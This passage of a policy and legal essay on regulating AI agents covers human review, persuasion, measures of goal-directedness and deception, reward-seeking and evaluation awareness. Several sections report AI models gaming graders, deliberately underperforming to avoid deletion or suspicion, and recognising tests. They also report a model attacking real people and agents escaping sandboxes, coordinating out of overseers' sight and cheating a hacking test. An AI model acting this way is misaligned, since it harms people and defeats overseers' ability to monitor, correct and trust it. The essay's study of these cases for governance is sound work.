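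Confidence was an equally poor guide for the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, though the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28% of these hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They readily noticed defects that a failed check exposed.

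Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding a defect creates repair work, so this gap doesn't show that reviewers would catch more defects if they had more time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Most of these cases show how hard it is to catch ordinary false statements. They are not clear examples of deception, because nobody has shown that the system misled people in a way that served a goal. A deceptive system would probably be harder to catch, since its false statements would not be random.

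*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs and should supervise the agents while they work. That would have helped with the shopping cart, since anyone watching the browser could have counted the items. But few companies will pay someone to watch an agent all day, because they usually use agents to save that person's time.

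### A system that can argue its case

A recruiter who doubts a recommendation can now often ask the system to explain it, and the explanation may persuade her. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI persuasion in experiments with 6,923 people. In text conversations about British policy issues, AI systems moved people's agreement with a position by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, moved it by about 8 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus.

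The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could also hardly tell when their partner was making things up, as their suspicions barely correlated with the share of false claims.

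The persuasive effect had shrunk from about 13 points to 2 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. This decline matters for elections, but it does little to reduce the risk in a human review, because the system has to be convincing only until the reviewer approves.

The participants were members of the public discussing politics, with no file to consult and no responsibility for a decision. A recruiter with the original application in front of her is in a better position. Still, the results suggest that limiting how much a system may write to a reviewer about each case would be an easy precaution. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would improve reviews.

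### Errors caught and errors added

Reviewers also overturn correct outputs. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

Chanda and colleagues' figures show how that can happen. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians were right in 31 of these. But they were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions the model got right. The model alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it.

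Patients are better off when their doctor uses the system than when the doctor works alone. But exemptions like Article 22's assume that adding a person makes an automated decision safer, and in this experiment adding a doctor to the system reduced accuracy.

The problem grows as systems improve. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 100 cases and a reviewer catches half of its mistakes. She adds more errors than she corrects if she wrongly overturns more than about one in 200 of its correct outputs.

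Defenders of human review can fairly object that this calculation treats all errors as equal. An army may accept ten cancelled strikes on real military targets if the reviewer prevents one strike on a school. The objection is strongest for rare, disastrous errors, but it holds only if the reviewer catches those errors in particular, which someone would have to test.

### What the legal standards address

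Legal standards for human involvement deal best with reviewers who don't understand a system, and worst with reviewers whom it misleads.

| Standard | Reviewer does not understand the output | Reviewer does not check it | Reviewer is misled by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Requires competence | Routine approval does not count | Reviewer should consider all relevant data |
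| California's ADMT rules | Reviewer must know how to interpret the output | Reviewer must analyse it | Reviewer must analyse other relevant information |
| Colorado's review on request | Requires training | Reviewer must not default to the output | Reviewer must consider the primary evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies |
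| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Requires training and a clear interface | No minimum time or limit on the number of targets | Requires testing and clear feedback on the system's status |

Colorado's standard protects best against a misleading system because it directs the reviewer to the primary evidence, although it applies only after a refusal. California's standard applies earlier, but its "other information" might include a second report from the same system, which would not be an independent check.

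The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that Article 14's provision on automation bias is weak. Professionals in its study who knew that their AI could lead them to discriminate followed it as often as their colleagues followed a fair AI.

All five standards describe the reviewer's knowledge, powers, duties or tools, but none requires evidence that she catches errors. *READY or Not* proposes that companies measure how often their reviewers succeed, or disclose the success rate they assume. A bank could measure a loan officer's success rate by adding 50 old loan files with known errors and 50 sound ones to her normal work, then counting how many of each she gets right. A regulator could then accept human involvement as meaningful only if the bank had run such a test and achieved a reasonable result.

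The known errors in such a test may not resemble the ones a deceptive system would produce, and a small landlord can't be expected to run experiments. But it is reasonable to ask a large lender to show that its staff are a safeguard before exempting it on that ground.

### The case for keeping the reviewer

Catching a third of a system's errors is much better than catching none when each error could cause someone to lose their home. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and those 28 would otherwise have remained in the code.

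Human review also has purposes besides accuracy, as it does in the arguments for Article 22. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU AI Act, links review to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. Green objects that a loan officer may be blamed for a vendor's faulty product. Both points can be right. It is fair to hold her responsible if she had the file and ignored it, but if her employer gave her only a misleading summary, the employer and the vendor should answer for the result.

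Reviewers can also improve. The programmers did better after seeing their mistakes, although practice may explain part of the gain. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who took a test of their unconscious associations beforehand were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes. Kahn and colleagues think training helped the cadets.

It isn't clear how well such gains would last in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled experiments with artificial tasks. Real reviewers have months to learn how a system behaves, but they may also see hundreds of correct outputs in a row. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described the effect: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

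Giving reviewers independent information is probably the most useful improvement, since it also helps those who are attentive. The study that found unfaithful claims in 37% of agents' reports also introduced a tool that compares such claims with the records of the work. The tool scored 93% on a measure that combines how many unfaithful claims it finds with how often it raises false alarms. A developer could use it to decide which parts of a report to check. But the tool depends on accurate records, so the company has to store them where the agent can't change or delete them.

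## Whether the law could define systems by their goals, planning and deception

Even a complete record of what an agent did may not show what it was trying to do. The shopping agent that split its $180 order may have been avoiding a manager's approval or simply buying from two suppliers. Most laws avoid this question by regulating something easier to check, such as a human's role, a system's intended use or the computation used in training. Some researchers want the law to address dangerous properties directly, which would require someone to measure those properties or find a good substitute.

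### Banning capable long-term planners

Suppose a company tells an agent to maximise a warehouse's profit over five years. The agent will fail if a manager switches it off in the second year, so it has an incentive to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying switched on. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.

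Cohen and colleagues also think that tests are unlikely to uncover these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. A test reveals little about whether an agent would escape unless the agent has a real chance to do so, and giving it that chance is dangerous. They therefore propose to prohibit developers from building such agents and to control the resources needed to build them. They would also make reporting mandatory.

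The proposal names goal-directed planning and uses it as a proxy for deception and oversight evasion, so it combines the first two steps of the four-step scale. A regulator would not have to prove that an agent had deceived anyone, which is a big advantage if deception is hard to prove. A capable planner has an incentive to avoid being switched off, but training might still produce one that allows it. The case for the ban therefore depends on how often planners act on that incentive.

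Chan, Salganik and colleagues offer a more gradual approach in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact: it affects the world without a person acting on its output
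- goal-directedness
- long-term planning

The four characteristics work better together than any one does alone. A chess program plans and pursues a goal, but its moves affect only the game. A thermostat directly affects a room, but its maker specified exactly what it should do. The warehouse agent has all four characteristics if it can place orders and change prices by itself.

A company can't tell from either list where the legal line is. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that by 2026 ordinary commercial developer tools could create teams of sub-agents from a single instruction. A ban on every system that plans would cover these tools, so the words "sufficiently capable" have to exclude most of them. If lawmakers define capability by computing power, they would be reusing the threshold already in frontier-model laws. If they define it by planning ability, a developer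 may not know whether the ban applies until it has trained the model.

### Regulating uses, companies or autonomy instead

The main alternative is to regulate what people use a system for and how it affects others, as the EU AI Act and Colorado's act do. An official can see that a hospital uses software to decide who gets a bed, and patients can show that they were harmed, without anyone knowing whether the software has goals. This approach works well for errors and bias, but it may miss an agent that deletes its developer's logs if the agent's intended use is harmless and it affects no one outside the company.

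In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest AI developers as organisations. The law might cover a company because of its spending on AI research and development, for example, rather than the properties of a particular model. Much of the danger that alignment researchers describe arises inside a company before it releases anything, and depends on how the company trains, tests and secures all its models. Spending is also fairly easy to verify, and a developer couldn't avoid the law by training a model slightly below a computing threshold.

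SB 53 already takes this approach in part by placing heavier duties on developers with large revenues. The approach works less well if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop. A start-up with a budget far below the threshold might build a deceptive agent by fine-tuning a model that another company has published. The law would also still have to define unacceptable deception for the companies it covers.

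A third option is to grade systems by autonomy, as Interface does with its five levels. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, rather than by the computing power behind them. A company can count these actions in an agent's logs, and the count is relevant to risk because an agent that takes 500 steps before anyone checks it can do more damage than one that takes five.

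The count is also easy to manipulate. An employer could have a clerk click "continue" after every 20 steps, which would turn one sequence of 500 into 25 short ones without making anyone safer. And an agent can deceive its user in a single step, as when the shopping agent hides a cheaper offer.

| Basis for regulation | What someone has to establish | When they can know it | Example it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
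| Goals, planning or deception | How the system behaves under different conditions | Mostly after training | A model that behaves well only during tests |
| Use and effects | What the system is for and whom it affects | Before sale, or after harm | An agent that deletes its developer's logs |
| The developer | The company's size or spending | Before training | A dangerous model from a small company |
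| Level of autonomy | How much the system does without a person | From its design or logs | An agent that deceives the person who approves each step |

A law could, for instance, use spending to decide which companies it covers and then require those companies to investigate deception by their systems. The companies would still need a way to investigate it.

### A formula for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal-based prediction assumes that the system pursues the goal with some degree of competence, and makes as few other assumptions as possible.

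For a system that makes a series of decisions, the formula is roughly:

MEG = maxᵦ E[ Σ ( log pᵦ(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here *d* is the action the system takes, *n* is the number of actions it could have taken, and pᵦ(d) is the probability the goal-based prediction gave to *d*. The sum (Σ) runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. β represents competence. When β is zero, the goal-based prediction is the same as random choice, and as β rises, the prediction gives the best action a higher probability. The formula uses whichever β fits the behaviour best, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

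MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the calculation is:

1. Random choice gives each move a probability of 0.5, and log 0.5 is −0.69.
2. The best goal-based prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away. Its average is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50.
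3. The difference is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, while a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

These scores measure the evidence for a goal. A score of 0.19 means that assuming a goal, rather than chance, makes each move about 1.2 times as probable, on a geometric average. After ten such moves, the evidence would typically favour the goal by about seven to one. After ten moves by the mouse that never misses, the evidence favours the goal by 1,024 to one.

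The measure does not change if someone rescales the goal, for instance by giving the cheese 20 points instead of ten, and it is zero if the system cannot affect the goal. In experiments with a simulated agent on a grid of 40 squares, scores fell as the agent's moves became more random. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable from the cheese's position. A regulator would have to check whether a system pursues or avoids the goal, as well as its score.

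### Why a threshold would not work

A law that regulated every system with a MEG score above some number could cover very simple devices, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. Suppose a thermostat decides once a minute whether to heat a room, and always makes the best choice for keeping it at 20 degrees. It makes 1,440 decisions a day at up to 0.69 each, so it would score about 1,000, far more than the perfect mouse.

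Dividing the MEG score by the number of decisions would help, but the thermostat would then get the same score as the perfect mouse, even though a description of the thermostat's switch predicts its behaviour just as well as a goal does. MEG doesn't account for this because it compares the goal's predictions only with chance.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Investigators have to run different policies in the system's environment, because records of past behaviour are not enough, and the computation may be infeasible for complex systems. The result also depends heavily on which variables the investigators choose. Almost any system looks goal-directed if its goal is defined as producing exactly the actions it produces, so measuring a language model against its own text would reveal very little. A low score is weak evidence that a system is safe, because the system may be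 pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, and because the score can change in new circumstances.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that goals have no fixed level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just food. Similarly, they argue, a language model that blocks administrators' access to its weights might be protecting itself, or it might be following a general security rule that happens to exclude administrators.

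Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real systems interact with people and other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it to mislead the other. An observer who models each mouse separately could mistake this bluff for a poor sense of smell, but modelling what each mouse expects of the other quickly becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard say that looking inside a system does not settle what its goals are either, because researchers still have to decide which goals to look for and what an internal state means.

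These objections are convincing against a general score for how goal-directed a system is, but less so against a narrow legal question. A regulator may only need to know whether an agent acts to keep people from switching it off, which doesn't require identifying all its goals. Investigators can test this by varying only whether a shutdown is coming and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. To check whether the agent is protecting itself or following a security rule, they can then have the administrators announce a harmless update instead. The answer still depends on how the experiment is set up, but this is also true of many findings that courts accept from expert witnesses.

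### What it takes to show that a system deceived someone

Researchers have also given deception a formal definition. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A system S deceives a target T about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
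2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the statement.

This requires more than the working definition, under which a system deceives if it causes a false belief in a way that serves its goal. But it doesn't require anyone to prove that S has a mind, because Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would act differently if it observed that the statement is false. It intends a result if that result gives it sufficient reason to act as it does, which means roughly that it would have been willing to do something else if the result had been guaranteed anyway.

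Sahbane and colleagues use a small war game as an example. A defender is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time, and only the defender knows which. It can defend or retreat. The attacker sees that choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets two points for avoiding an attack and one point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

A weak defender's best strategy is to defend anyway. The attacker then assumes the defender is strong and leaves, and the defender gets two points. If the defender retreated, the attacker would attack, and the defender would get only one. To test whether the defender intends to prevent the attack, suppose the attacker will stay away whatever the defender does. The weak defender would then retreat and get three points, so in the original game it defends in order to prevent the attack. It has deceived the attacker, because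 the attacker falsely believes that the defender is strong and the defender does not believe this itself.

The same questions apply to the recruitment system that rejects people for gaps in their employment but reports "lack of experience". Would the recruiter have decided differently if she had known the real reason? Would the system report the real reason if she were certain to accept the rejection anyway? Does the system's scoring treat the applicant as inexperienced, or does adding five years of experience leave the score unchanged?

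These questions are about what would have happened in other circumstances, so nobody can answer them from the rejection letter alone. An investigator has to rerun the system with changed inputs, which requires access to the same version of the model and to the instructions and data it had. For the first question, the investigator also has to find out what the recruiter would have done, which may be the hardest part because people don't report reliably on their own decisions.

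Sahbane and colleagues use a computer to check every possible situation in the war game, which is simple enough to allow it. They warn that checking every situation may become intractable for realistic problems. A language model can receive practically unlimited inputs, so an investigator can only test a sample and may miss the conditions in which the model deceives.

Their experiments also illustrate a choice for lawmakers between prohibiting all influence and prohibiting only deception. One method trained the system as if it had no influence on the other player. This stopped deception in both games, but the system learned nothing in the second, where it could succeed only by giving the other player useful information. A second method blocked only strategies that met the definition of deception, and the system learned to report honestly. Prohibiting all influence is easier to enforce, but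 it also prevents a system from being useful.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train many AI models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader will score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

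The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents stating that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Then they put both copies in a situation where the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

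The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, which had focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more than the earlier version's on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

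They also used trivial questions of programming style that had nothing to do with honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the side the models took changed comparatively little.

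This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader. It doesn't show that models on sale behave the same way, because these versions had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents. The documents that praised completion barely changed its behaviour, while those that praised honesty improved it a lot.

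That last result makes it harder for regulators to rely on honesty tests. Suppose a law allowed a company to release a model only if the model lied in fewer than 10% of the cases in an official test. A reward-seeking model that recognised that the test rewarded honesty could pass easily. It might then break its promises in an office where it believed that only finished work was rewarded.

The experiment also offers regulators a better method, which is to train a belief about what the grader wants into the model instead of telling it. Telling the model works poorly because some models respond as if it were a trap. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Training largely avoids this problem, but it requires retraining copies of the model, so outside investigators could use the method on a closed model only if the developer gave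 them access.

### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that someone is testing it. Anthropic's own investigations found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 were more aware of their situation than its other recent models, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

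A model that suspects it is being tested hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, since it may behave the same way when it suspects nothing, like a driving student who drives as carefully the day after the exam. The important question is whether the model would behave differently if it did not suspect a test. Behaving consistently in both situations is called evaluation invariance, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about it.

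Anthropic reported one relevant measure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal states looked for signs that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, readers cannot tell from these figures whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

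Regulators can't reliably detect deception by asking the model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A regulator who searched the transcripts for phrases like "this looks like a test" would have missed most of the cases in which the model recognized one. IAPS also describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test but deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

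Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, warns that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence that evaluations provide, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding it. This weakens the evidence from passing a legal test much more than the evidence from failing one. If a model behaves well when it may have known that it was being watched, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it does elsewhere. But a model that attacks someone during a test has at least shown that it will do so under some conditions.

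A developer could object that a model is entitled to attack people it believes are simulated, just as a player may shoot opponents in a video game. An incident during AISI's testing in July 2026 is a reason to be sceptical of this defence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

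Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and made its diesel engines run cleaner during them. European regulators later added tests on real roads, which are harder for software to detect. AI regulators could likewise examine a sample of logs from ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the tests, so investigators could find it and prove what it was for. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company that developed it intending this.

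The need for legal certainty makes this harder. Companies reasonably want to know in advance what a test contains and what score they need. But the more precisely the law describes the test, the easier it is for a developer to train for it and for a model to recognise it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the standard and methods but keep the individual scenarios secret and replace them regularly, as examination boards do with their questions. This would make memorisation less useful, although a model could still notice that a scenario was artificial.

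Developers do not rely on behavioural tests alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Besides behavioural tests, its argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely draws on experience with earlier models and an analysis of how the company trained the current ones. The report separately considers whether monitoring and security measures would prevent harm if that argument were wrong. A law could require developers to submit this kind of argument for outside review. This would be harder to administer than a pass mark because reviewers would have to judge whether several imperfect kinds of evidence together support the conclusion, but a single test score isn't enough to support it.

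### The dispute over scheming research

Some researchers question the experimental evidence that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Enthusiastic researchers reported sentences that were often imitations or responses to a trainer's cues. The paper argues that work on scheming similarly relies too much on striking anecdotes, uses too few controls, has a weak theoretical framework, and is too quick to describe models in human terms.

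The criticism matters for law because enforcing a statute that prohibits deception requires evidence that can withstand cross-examination. If the evidence were a transcript in which a model announces a plan to lie, a defence lawyer would ask how many transcripts the researchers had read before finding it, and whether their instructions had practically told the model to lie.

Defenders of the research can answer that one well-documented case can show that something is possible, which is often what a safety test is meant to find out. This is a good defense of warnings based on the research, but a much weaker defense of claims about how often models scheme or why. A law that restricts a product will usually depend on such claims.

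Better experiments are a more complete answer and can meet many of the objections. Højmark and colleagues compared opposite conditions, used a fictional EU regulation as a control, and reported rates with margins of error. They also tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please. Some of the paper's most vivid evidence is still anecdotal, and the captions describe the example transcripts as cherry-picked. A regulator should give much more weight to the rates than to those examples.

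### How courts infer intent

Lawyers respond differently to the difficulty of measuring goals. Courts routinely decide what people intended, even though nobody can observe a defendant's intentions. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law uses intent to assign responsibility, not to describe someone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American contract case, a man claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although a company has no mind.

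Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and attribute it to the people or companies responsible, rather than put the system itself on trial. In one experiment, they told an agent to build a small web server and then obstructed it with missing software, permission errors, conflicts and corrupted files. In 50 runs, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. When people persist in this way, courts commonly treat it as a sign of purpose.

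The experiment shows that agents can be persistent, but the agent was pursuing the goal its user had given it, as a good agent should. If a regulator treated persistence as a warning sign, every competent coding agent would be suspect. The finding is more useful in a lawsuit, because an owner could hardly describe the result as a random glitch if the agent had tried six different ways around a security block.

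Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework called operational agency, which courts would use after something has gone wrong. It treats three observable features of a system as substitutes for the usual questions about a person:

- goal-directedness, in place of intent
- predictive processing, in place of foresight
- safety architecture, in place of the standard of care

In one hypothetical case, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for the copying, and the agents cannot be sued. Under the framework, a court would map how the user, the developer and the agents contributed, then divide responsibility among the people and companies. Safety architecture may be the most practical of the three features, because a court can examine whether the developer had installed a limit on copying,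 and it does not have to decide what the agent's goal was.

The comparison with human intent works well for the shopping agent that split its order. A court could look at how the agent handled earlier purchases and whether the $100 limit appears in its logs. It could also have the agent run again with the limit raised to $200, an experiment that would be impossible with a human employee. If the agent then places a single order for $180, the limit probably caused the split.

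AI systems also sometimes leave unusually direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. In its reasoning, the model wrote that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A prosecutor could use a similar note by a human defendant as evidence of intent.

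But judges and jurors interpret human conduct using a lifetime of experience with other people. They know roughly what fear, greed or embarrassment leads people to do. They have no comparable experience with AI models, whose stated reasons may have little to do with their actions. If a person attacked someone after admitting that the attack would cause real harm, a jury would probably infer that the attacker intended or at least accepted the harm. When Mythos 5 gives one answer to a question and acts on another during a task, it is much less clear which answer reveals its goal. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain kinds of situation, rather than as a fixed trait.

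The comparison also fails for scope tests, because courts infer intent from conduct and an untrained model has not done anything yet.

Attribution creates a further problem when the developer is the victim. If an agent lies to a customer, it may be fair to hold its owner responsible for the lie. SB 53's deception clause, however, covers a model that deceives its own developer. Attributing the model's purpose to the developer would mean that the company had deceived itself. Under an existing exception in agency law, courts generally do not attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer when the employee acts against the employer. A court could still find the developer negligent for ignoring warning signs, but that would depend on what the developer did, and the model's apparent intent would matter only as background.

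Legislators could make the inference easier by deciding who has to produce the evidence. If log entries about a forbidden change have disappeared, a statute could presume that the agent deleted them to avoid monitoring unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer has the model, the instructions and the remaining logs, so it is best placed to run experiments that test the presumption. The rule would also give the developer a reason to preserve all three, though this may be expensive for a small company.

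The model might detect that such a rerun is a test and behave better than it did the first time, so investigators should begin by repeating the original conditions. If the agent no longer deletes the entries, the rerun has not reproduced the incident, and the developer should not be able to use the rerun to rebut the presumption.

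## Five systems tested against each definition

A court has to decide what an AI system was trying to do only if a law applies to the system. Applying every definition to the same five systems shows how often one does. A system counts as "covered" only if a law's main duties apply to it; meeting the law's definition is not enough. The comparison treats rules that start later, such as Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk requirements, as already in force.

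### A fixed credit-scoring formula

A credit agency scores applicants by adding points for steady employment and deducting points for missed payments. A lender automatically refuses everyone who scores below 600. The formula hasn't changed for years, and anyone could work out a score with a pocket calculator.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers the credit-scoring formula because nobody takes part in calculating the score and, under the SCHUFA ruling, the score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Colorado's act also covers the formula, since lending is a consequential decision and the score determines the outcome. The formula meets California's definition because it substantially replaces a human decision, but the state's privacy act exempts much of the data that federal credit-reporting and banking laws already protect.

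Whether the formula is an AI system under the EU AI Act depends on how the points were set. If the agency's staff chose them, the formula only executes rules that people wrote, so it is not an AI system. If a computer derived them from 100,000 old loans, the formula may well be a high-risk system, though the Commission's confusing passage on established statistical methods might exclude it. The applicant could get the same score and the same refusal in both cases.

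Neither the Pentagon's directive nor SB 53 applies, because the formula is not a weapon and adding up a dozen numbers takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### A language model that shortlists job applicants

An employer gives a language model 200 applications. The model returns 20 names with a one-sentence explanation for each, and a recruiter approves the list.

Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules both apply to the employer if the reviewer approves the model's output without opening any files, but they probably don't if she properly reviews all 200 applications. Colorado's act and the EU AI Act cover the model either way.

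If the model is a frontier model, its developer has duties under SB 53, but none of them concern hiring. A biased shortlist isn't a catastrophic risk even if 50,000 employers use the same model, because the definition counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. The deception clause wouldn't apply if the model gave the recruiter false reasons, because she doesn't work for the developer.

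### Software that assigns targets to drones

An army's command software combines pictures from 40 drones, ranks the vehicles it finds and gives each armed drone a target. Depending on the mode, an officer either approves every target or only starts the mission.

If the operator only starts the mission, the drones and the software together select and engage targets without her, so the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons should apply, though their wording leaves some doubt about whether the software is part of the weapon. If she approves every target, the senior review required by those rules doesn't apply.

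Choosing whom to attack is among the most serious decisions anyone can make about a person, but none of the laws on decisions about people cover it. The GDPR does not extend to national security, Colorado's list of consequential decisions doesn't include it, and California's regulations concern businesses. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Of the rules considered here, only the directive applies to the US military.

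### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI has published a technical report on the incident. METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour separately, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found.

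OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet.

The problems had started in May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach. The agent tried to get onto the internet and failed. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. It left the note on an internal server that OpenAI provided for downloading software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

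OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. Around 26 May, a team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff said the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity made the server unavailable, and the next day responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, introduced new restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

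On 8 July an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and started a new message board. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. They soon worked out how the test generated the secret codes they were supposed to capture, which let them cheat on ExploitGym tasks in general.

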